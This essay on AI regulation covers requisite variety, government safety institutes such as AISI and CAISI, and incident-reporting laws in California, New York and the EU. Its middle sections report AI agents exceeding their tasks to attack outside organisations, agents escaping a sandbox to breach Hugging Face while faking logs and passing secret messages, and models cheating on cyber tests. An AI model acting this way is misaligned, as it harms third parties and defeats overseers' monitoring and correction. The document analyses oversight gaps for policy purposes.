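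These replies are right about the theorem, since a truth of arithmetic can be useful, but they do not answer Dewhurst's complaint about how people apply it. The photographer needs twenty settings because his camera does not adjust itself, and someone who took the law as a fact about all photography might never think of building one that does. Similarly, a reader convinced that regulators must match developers in variety might spend everything on experts and overlook the power to halt or the patching of software.

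Adding terms for repeated outcomes and buffering makes the law of requisite variety fit its apparent counterexamples. The formula is then always true, but it yields a prediction only once someone has measured those terms. For AI regulation, measuring them is most of the effort, and citing the law does not remove the need to find out which responses would work against which problems.

### What the regulator never learns

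The channel version holds up better because it makes fewer assumptions about the table. Let Y be everything that reaches the regulator about a disturbance D, through reports, tests, complaints or the press. The response R can depend on D only through Y, and so

I(D;R) ≤ I(D;Y) ≤ H(Y)

where I(D;R) is the information that the response carries about the disturbance. However many powers an agency has, its choice among them cannot reflect a difference that its information does not contain. If two situations reach it as the same report, it will treat them alike, or differ only by chance.

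In the original table, a report of only "passed" or "failed" carries at most one bit, so the regulator can usefully choose between at most two of its four responses. It can then limit the outcomes to four at best, compared with two when it sees every disturbance. It can reach four only if the odd-numbered disturbances happen to pass and the even-numbered ones fail. If the report instead separates 1 to 4 from 5 to 8, which looks more natural, at least five outcomes remain possible.

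That calculation still uses the condition about columns, but the inequality above does not, nor does it require anyone to count all the ways a model can fail. It also holds if the developer is hostile, since a developer that controls the report can only make Y less informative. Most objections to the larger argument do not apply to the inequality. Halting remains a partial exception, because a regulator that cannot tell two situations apart can stop the release in both. It then loses the benefit of the harmless release, whereas allowing both means accepting the harm from the other.

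Janssen's report is mostly about this narrower problem. He argues that a record is enough to answer a question only if its contents determine the answer. In his main example, one AI agent in a firm is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to the firm's trading desk. The firm has broken the rules only if information from the documents got into the messages. A log that lists both actions looks the same either way, even with proof that nobody has tampered with it, so somebody has to record what each message drew on.

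Janssen predicts that more logging of the same kind would bring diminishing returns. He claims that the missing facts are necessary but not sufficient, since a complete record may still be false, or its readers may be incompetent or slow. He has designed an experiment in which experts would try to answer such questions from three kinds of record, and says that his criterion fails if people with bare logs do as well as those with the full record. As of July 2026 he had not run the experiment.

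Some experimental support comes from a different setting. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested Ashby's requirements on language models that act as judges, whose reports feed back into a loop. The loop scored −0.120 on the paper's measure when the judge saw none of the constraints in an instruction, 0.042 when it saw 63% of them, and 0.048 when it saw all of them, so the remaining 37% added very little.

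The paper also varied the form of the judge's report, from a single score through free text to more structured formats. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most 2.3 bits, and the scores the judges gave carried 1.56. But the results depended on the accuracy of the reports, not the number of bits in them. The figures do not transfer to government agencies, because the judges were language models and their reports went into an automatic loop, not to a committee. The same pattern is still plausible for agencies. A developer that sends a regulator 5,000 pages supplies a very large number of bits but may still leave out the one result that would have changed the decision.

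Capacity can also be less of a problem than Turnbull assumes. Another of Ashby's exercises concerns an insect that has to detect ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second. This requires 10 bits a second, and the insect's optic nerve can carry 2,000. For most of the year, an agency may likewise have more capacity than it needs, with few incidents to consider and plenty of time. But Telukunta and colleagues are right that capacity has to be sufficient at the peak. Officials who could easily handle six incidents spread over a year could be overwhelmed if all six happened in one week.

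### Looking for weak points

One can apply this to a particular agency by looking for two situations that would produce the same report and asking whether any single response would be acceptable in both. Suppose a developer reports that its new model could not help novices make a biological weapon. The report would be the same whether the testers spent three months trying to draw out the ability or gave up after an afternoon. Allowing the release would be sensible in the first case but reckless in the second, and halting it would block a harmless model in the first. The agency needs to know how the tests were done. It can ask the developer to describe them, whereas hiring ten more people to read the same report would not help.

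A pair like this marks a place where the agency could fail, but it does not show that the agency will. The model that received the careless test may lack the ability, the developer may discover its mistake, or nobody may try to misuse the model. Predicting failure would require estimating how often each situation arises and what the developer and everyone else would do about it, which the variety argument does not do. An agency with no such pairs could still fail, because its officials might have every relevant fact and choose the wrong response, or choose the right one too late.

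## Safety institutes: testing capacity inside government

Safety institutes are government bodies whose own staff test AI models, so a government can learn of a hazard even if the developer missed it or left it out of its report. In Hood's scheme, an institute is a detector that draws on organisation, whereas a duty to file reports draws on authority.

Britain founded its institute, AISI, in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with similar bodies, many of which had British help.

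### From access to publication

A pre-release evaluation starts when a developer gives the institute a version of its model. Major developers do this for AISI under voluntary agreements, often with more access than paying customers get. Developers normally add filters that block dangerous requests, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute can switch some of these off as a trusted partner. This lets testers measure both how well the filters work and what the model could do for someone who got past them.

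The testers then choose tasks. According to techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies, AISI concentrates on misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published by AISI, also describes planned studies of how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do. AISI uses two kinds of test for cyber attacks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, which tests one skill at a time, the model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must chain dozens of steps together, as a real attacker would.

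A model can behave differently on each attempt, so AISI runs its tests several times. It also caps the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model can process. AISI found that performance on its ranges was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a model that fails a task might succeed with a higher cap.

AISI's staff also need to check the scores, which they do partly by analysing transcripts of what the model did at each step. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may overstate a model's skill.

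AISI tells the developer what it found, but it has no say over the release. It describes its results as early warnings and does not certify models as safe. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that companies cannot prepare their models for the tests, which is one answer to the gaming that Hood and Bevan found in the health service. It publishes only some of its results, because many contain commercial or security secrets. Because of this secrecy, outsiders, including members of Parliament, have to take much of the work on trust.

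### What AISI's tests have found

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model had completed a challenge at that level before April 2025. It could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

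AISI then received a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good models could easily score 3 and 6 by chance, but the newer version also finished a range that its predecessor had not. A test result can therefore go out of date without the developer announcing a new model.

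The ranges were easier than most real targets. They had no active defenders, the model started with access to the network, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Another limit is that tests become too easy as models improve. By May, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main cyber suite on every attempt, even with a tight cap on tokens. If every strong model gets full marks, the suite can't be used to compare them. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences, so part of its growing budget goes on keeping its tests as informative as they used to be.

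AISI's testing has also exposed a hazard its staff had not expected. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a cyber evaluation of seven models. In 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents had gone beyond their task and directed unauthorised, potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and its investigation has found no resulting harm.

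The conditions were unusual, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also overstepped when the instructions were sound. AISI does not know how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. In a 2025 letter about the institute's new name, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. These 10 runs are direct evidence for that possibility, but they do not show how often such behaviour occurs elsewhere.

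The incident also showed the pacing problem inside the institute. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it was too slow to revisit this judgment. The activity began on 25 July, but nobody noticed for three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It is now adding such monitoring and tightening its control over internet access. A government that tests dangerous models can become a source of disturbances, so it has to use some of its new capacity to contain its own tests.

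Developers' own documents offer some evidence that AISI finds flaws they miss. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they know of. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of the department responsible for AISI, put the total at dozens. Presumably the developers had not found these flaws themselves, which would mean that AISI widened the range of problems that somebody could detect. But a developer decides what goes into its card, and listing flaws it has already fixed makes it look diligent. The cards are much weaker evidence about any problems that AISI reported and the developer did not fix.

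### Tools that other testers can use

AISI also increases the capacity of testers outside Britain by giving away its software. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a toolkit for evaluating AI models. AISI uses Inspect for many of its own tests, and according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it too. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes a companion collection of dozens of ready-made tests in subjects such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity, which AISI built with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. AISI has also helped CAISI and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research adopt its tools for isolating AI agents during tests. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook that sets out its methods.

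A small institute saves months of engineering by downloading such tools, and institutes that use the same toolkit can compare results more easily. In the UK government's launch announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, Ian Hogarth, then AISI's chair, said he hoped Inspect would be a "building block" for others.

The gain in variety is smaller than the gain in speed. Ten institutes that run the same tests would probably miss the same hazards, and developers can study public tests and train their models to pass them. The toolkit itself is less prone to both problems, because each institute can use it to write its own tests and keep them private. Specialisation would probably add more variety, for example if one institute concentrated on biological weapons and another on attacks against power stations. AISI already works with CAISI, and in July 2026 they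 published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### The withheld models

AISI needs access to a model to test it, but has no legal power to demand that access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and did not give it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time that AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, confirmed it in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

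On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says Politico cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The US official justified the request by saying that American systems should be secure before partner countries received the models.

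That official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but AISI had tested Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before their release. Perhaps US agencies had finished with those models first, or perhaps the policy was less settled than the official suggested. It is also unclear whether the request was why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic seems to have complied with the request, but Bloomberg reported that the company had given AISI no explanation.

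The British government publicly played down the effect while lobbying privately. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request, and the next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

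Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days, the interval between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. How much access AISI regained is also uncertain, because the only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not among the companies in Politico's report. Narayan told journalists that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

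AISI therefore needs developers' goodwill, but goodwill is not enough, because the developers answer to another government. During those weeks AISI kept its staff, ranges and methods, and it could still test models such as Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. But for at least one model, it lost the chance to find problems in time for the developer to fix them before release.

### CAISI and the problem of being heard

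The American institute, CAISI, has the advantage of belonging to the government that has jurisdiction over most frontier developers. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in force in revised form.

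Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on what CAISI finds. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it, and that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But the decision came from a struggle among presidential advisers and cabinet members, and CAISI's results appear to have had little influence on it.

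In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, which some attributed to its dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. The administration has also limited what CAISI can tell others. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the new agreements, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still came out on AISI's website in July.

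Unpublished results can still inform officials, but Congress, the states and foreign governments do not see them. The system cards that credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities list none from CAISI. CAISI has less than a third of AISI's staff and may have found fewer, or it may have reported vulnerabilities in ways the cards do not reflect.

AISI is not a regulator either, so legal status does not explain the difference in influence. Transformer points to AISI's connections. The institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Such connections can get findings to people with power quickly, but they can also be lost quickly when the government changes.

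### Whether institutes should have legal powers

A power to demand access would secure the institute's role as a detector, and a power to order a fix or delay a release would also make it an effector. The British government has so far sought neither power for AISI. Narayan told MPs in April 2026 that the law should regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build an evidence base for government decisions (Hansard).

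Regulation at the point of use does not cover accidents that happen before anyone uses a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering statutory requirements (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Some British politicians have also pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for stricter rules on American developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ending AISI's dependence on goodwill would require legislation, but they instead propose that AISI help build a British industry of AI testers and lead research on problems such as tracing what AI agents do.

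The main argument against legal powers is that they could make developers less candid, and an institute relies on that candour. At present a finding by AISI means some extra work for the developer and perhaps some embarrassment. If the same finding could lead to a fine or a ban, the company's lawyers would want to check whatever its engineers handed over, and the company would have a reason to provide only what the law required. Early versions of a model, access with the filters off and frank conversations about known weaknesses are hard to specify in a statute. De Zoete himself credited AISI's "trusted relationships" for its ability to test a range of leading models. An institute that had to defend its findings in court might also have to reveal the methods it now keeps secret.

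This seems plausible, but there is little evidence of how large the effect would be. The EU's AI Office has had the power to compel access only since August 2026, so a fair comparison with AISI will take time. The argument also applies more strongly to the power to punish than to the power to demand access. A statute could let an institute demand access and leave enforcement to a different body. In many countries, air accident investigators can likewise demand evidence but do not regulate airlines. This separation would only partly protect candour, because a serious finding would still have to reach the enforcer for anyone to act on it.

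A British power to demand access would also have done little in September. The obstacle was a request from the developers' own government, and a British order would have left the companies facing conflicting demands from two governments. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the United States. Such a condition would work best for models whose developers want British customers.

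Legal status could also make an institute more accountable. In September 2026, Byrne complained to de Zoete that AISI had left his parliamentary committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). A statute could require AISI to report to Parliament regularly, which matters more if most of its results remain secret.

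In the United States, CAISI mainly needs protection from its own government. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its existing functions into law, so an administration could not abolish them on its own. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 (FedScoop). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the bill CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety.

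A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier companies to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, though the companies would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. When Transformer wrote about the draft, its sponsors had not introduced it, and it had lost most Democratic support because of a provision overriding state laws. The committee's bill orders a study of whether CAISI needs more authority but gives it no power over developers.

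## Mandated disclosure and incident reports

A government with few testers of its own can still require developers to report what they know. California already does this, New York will from 1 January 2027, and the EU combines reporting duties with powers to inspect. These duties cost the state little because the developer pays for the monitoring and for the people who interpret the results.

A report adds to a regulator's capacity only if it is true and arrives while somebody can still act on it. The recipient also has to understand it and have a response that depends on its contents. The regulator's response R can reflect a disturbance D only as far as the report Y does. If Z is what the developer itself knows, and the report has no other source, the chain has one more link:

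I(D;R) ≤ I(D;Y) ≤ I(D;Z)

A legislature can bring what a developer reports closer to what it knows about its models by punishing silence and false statements. To increase what the developer knows, the legislature has to make it monitor its models more closely.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act usually goes by its bill number, SB 53. The text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

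- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

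A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

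Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so. The maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of these companies.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a Wikipedia article copied to Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the same four kinds of incident. The main difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

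Accounts written before the final amendment of March 2026 differ on when the 72 hours begin. According to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes a standard of "reasonable belief". A company that strongly suspects an incident but hasn't finished investigating would have to report under the second wording but could wait under the first.

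The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines these incidents by their results, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must then update its report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code but Meta has not.

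| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
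| Regular documents | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, and summaries of the risks of internal use | Nearly the same, plus registration | Technical documentation on request, and under the code a safety report by the date of release |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

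California requires developers to send summaries of internal risks every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. These summaries matter because many hazards appear before a model's release.

### The attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim noticed before the developer did. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives most of the dates from 16 July:

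- **11–13 July:** The agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that autonomous agents have attacked it. OpenAI contacts the company about the attack that day.
- **19 July:** OpenAI connects intrusions in its own systems with a cyber evaluation and starts to revoke the affected credentials.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it has found in its investigation. Hugging Face has already done so, and OpenAI realises that its own agents were the attackers.
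- **21 July:** OpenAI publishes its first account, as Fortune (2026) reports.

California had the only state law of this kind in force, and it did not require a report of the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The agents' behaviour came close to the statutory definition of a catastrophic risk. They carried out a cyber attack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct that can create such a risk. But the harm was far too small to meet the definition, with no deaths or injuries and nothing near $1 billion of damage.

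The deception category might still have applied. The outside investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the lack of a reporting duty partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but that exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. The greater obstacle is probably the requirement that the deception materially increase catastrophic risk, which leaves a good deal to the company's judgment.

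Legislators had considered wider definitions. New York's original bill covered incidents that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These could include "events that haven’t yet led to harm", according to a spokesman for the bill's sponsor quoted by San Francisco Public Press. The bill also anticipated models that act without a user's request. Its wording would fairly clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack, but the final law moved closer to California's.

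### The Australian portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. For the first 44 to 74 of those days, depending on when in August it found out, OpenAI could not report the incident because it did not know about it. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government.

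The next table shows what the reporting deadlines would have been if both incidents had qualified under each set of rules. It uses the EU code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches and gives a range for the Australian case because the deadline depends on the day of discovery.

| Rule | Hugging Face (OpenAI knew on 20 July) | Australian portal (OpenAI knew in August) |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 4 August | 16 August to 15 September |
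| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | 4 August to 3 September |
| EU code, 5 days | 25 July | 6 August to 5 September |
| What OpenAI did | Published on 21 July | Told the government on 10 September |

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face came before all three deadlines. Its message to Australia would have missed the New York and EU deadlines, and would have met California's only if the company had found out on 26 August or later.

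The dates for the Hugging Face incident depend on treating 20 July as the day of discovery. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If such a warning sign counted as discovery, a 15-day reporting period starting at the end of May would have ended in mid-June, weeks before the attack. But staff who see an agent behave oddly may not recognise the start of a serious incident. Starting the reporting period at every anomaly would produce many reports of harmless events, though waiting for certainty would reward slow investigations.

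Reports under these rules might not have reached the right people either. California's deadline applies wherever the victim is, but the report goes to state officials, who may pass it to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The Act does not mention foreign governments, so a timely report about the Australian files could have satisfied the law without the Australian government hearing of it. Under the EU code, a report would have gone to Brussels only if the incident fell within European rules, which is doubtful for files in Australia.

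Shorter deadlines reduce only the time between discovery and report. Cutting California's 15 days to New York's three would save at most 12 days, and OpenAI took at least 44 days to discover the Australian incident. In the Hugging Face case, the agents may also have made detection harder. Logs were faked, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. An agent that can interfere with the developer's instruments reduces Z, and penalties for late reporting will not restore it.

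In August 2026 OpenAI proposed rules that would help with this. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the duty would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits this description, and the Australian incident would if the agent got past a security control. Eighteen days before OpenAI's request, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether the change could pass in time.

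### Employees and victims as other channels

The inequality above assumes the company's report is the state's only source. An employee who knows something the company leaves out can give the state information that is in Z but missing from Y.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses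 it, and share the complaints with directors every quarter.

The definition of a covered employee includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sees a colleague delete an embarrassing test result may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects him if he reports a breach of the Act. What the employee reports matters just as much. An employee who told the state about the Hugging Face attack could not claim protection on the ground that the company failed to report it, because the company had no duty to do so. He would need evidence of catastrophic danger or another breach, such as a departure from the company's published framework.

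The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's law contains no equivalent protection for employees. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has an online tool for confidential reports. The directive may do little for an engineer in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

Victims and other outsiders can also report incidents. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports and may ignore the rest. Outside reporting worked better than developer reporting in July, when Hugging Face told the public and law enforcement about the intrusion four days before OpenAI knew that it was responsible (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). However, victims can report only the attacks they notice, and they may not know whose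 model was responsible.

### Reports as self-declarations

Regulators cannot easily check most of what developers tell them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories warn that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about computing power and test results.

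SB 53 relies on the threat of punishment. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that sincerely reports the result of a poor test commits no offence. Prosecutors would also need evidence that a statement was false, and much of that evidence would be inside the company.

Self-declarations still have some value, because a company that puts a claim in writing takes a legal risk if an employee or a later incident contradicts it. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, but must keep the full versions for five years, so investigators can compare what a company published with what it knew. This makes lying riskier but does little when a company doesn't know that its claims are wrong.

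Voluntary disclosure is a weaker alternative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 without a legal duty to do so. But Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. KQED points out that other developers' silence does not prove they had no such incidents. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests their reports had not given it a full count.

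### Too many reports, or too few

A small office could receive more reports than it can read. In AISI's July evaluation, agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, which is probably unusually high, a developer with 10,000 runs would have about 800 cases to consider. If it had to report each one separately, a single company could occupy the AI Office's whole safety team.

Legislators can limit the volume by requiring very little information at first. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. Officials can read such a report in minutes and ask for more when it seems serious. The EU code's updates and final report supply detail about incidents that remain unresolved. Grouping cases by cause also helps, as long as the cases in a group need the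 same response. AISI's single report on its 10 runs was more useful than 10 separate reports would have been.

Under California's present rules, the more likely problem is a lack of reports. If the Office of Emergency Services receives none, it cannot tell whether nothing went wrong, agents attacked another company without killing anybody, a developer missed an incident, or a developer noticed one and did not report it. If a developer has a one-in-fifty chance of a reportable incident in a given year, whether a report arrives conveys only 0.14 bits on average. That would be enough if reports only had to warn of catastrophes, but the legislature also wanted them to keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks".

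Someone also has to understand the reports and be able to act on them. The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters, and the Act does not require it to employ anyone who can judge a model's behaviour. It can review a report and pass it on. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to report, for misleading statements or for breaking its own framework, but an incident is not itself a violation. The state may therefore be unable to respond to a truthful report under SB 53, although other laws may apply. The Act would be more useful if officials decided in advance which agency would act on each kind of report.

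### Learning what to omit

Detailed definitions of a reportable incident show a company what it may leave out. The company is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, since its report has to explain why. A legal team that knows the rules can describe a model's deception as a software fault, or conclude that it did not increase catastrophic risk "materially". Because the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company may also prefer not to look hard for incidents.

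SB 53 gives large developers some reason to look for critical safety incidents. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to these incidents, and the Attorney General can sue if the company does not follow it. A company that promised to monitor its agents and then stopped could be liable even if it never discovered an incident. However, its lawyers can reduce this risk by keeping the promise vague.

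The state could require companies to report near misses, such as an agent that leaves its test environment but does no damage. Companies would then have fewer chances to argue that an event was too small to count, and officials would see patterns before a serious accident. But officials would also receive more reports, many of them trivial, and developers would worry about leaks. SB 53 partly addresses that worry by exempting incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports from public records requests.

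### The first reports under SB 53

Because of that exemption, outsiders know very little about how the law has worked. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, and the Attorney General must publish one on employees' complaints. Both reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Because there are so few frontier developers, the authorities may have to leave out most of the informative details of an incident to avoid identifying the company.

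Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She added that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for an incident report. Developers may therefore have filed no incident reports, which would be consistent with perfect compliance.

The earliest public allegation of a breach concerned OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that the company had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The group could make its case because OpenAI had to publish its safety documents, but nobody outside the state government could check the confidential reports in the same way.

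## Third-party auditors and embedded evaluators

Outsiders cannot easily check what a developer tells the state, and the agencies that receive its reports have few staff who could try. Several American states have therefore turned to private specialists. A developer opens its records, models or offices to an outside firm, and the state makes sure the firm is competent and honest.

Suppose three firms audit six developers. A state that watched the developers directly would have to follow six sets of models that change every few weeks. If it watches the auditors instead, it can ask each of them much the same questions every year, such as who pays it, where its staff used to work, and how many known flaws it missed. This makes the state's task smaller and more uniform, provided that somebody asks those questions. If the state accepts whatever the auditors report, they only filter the information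 it receives.

### Documents, models and offices

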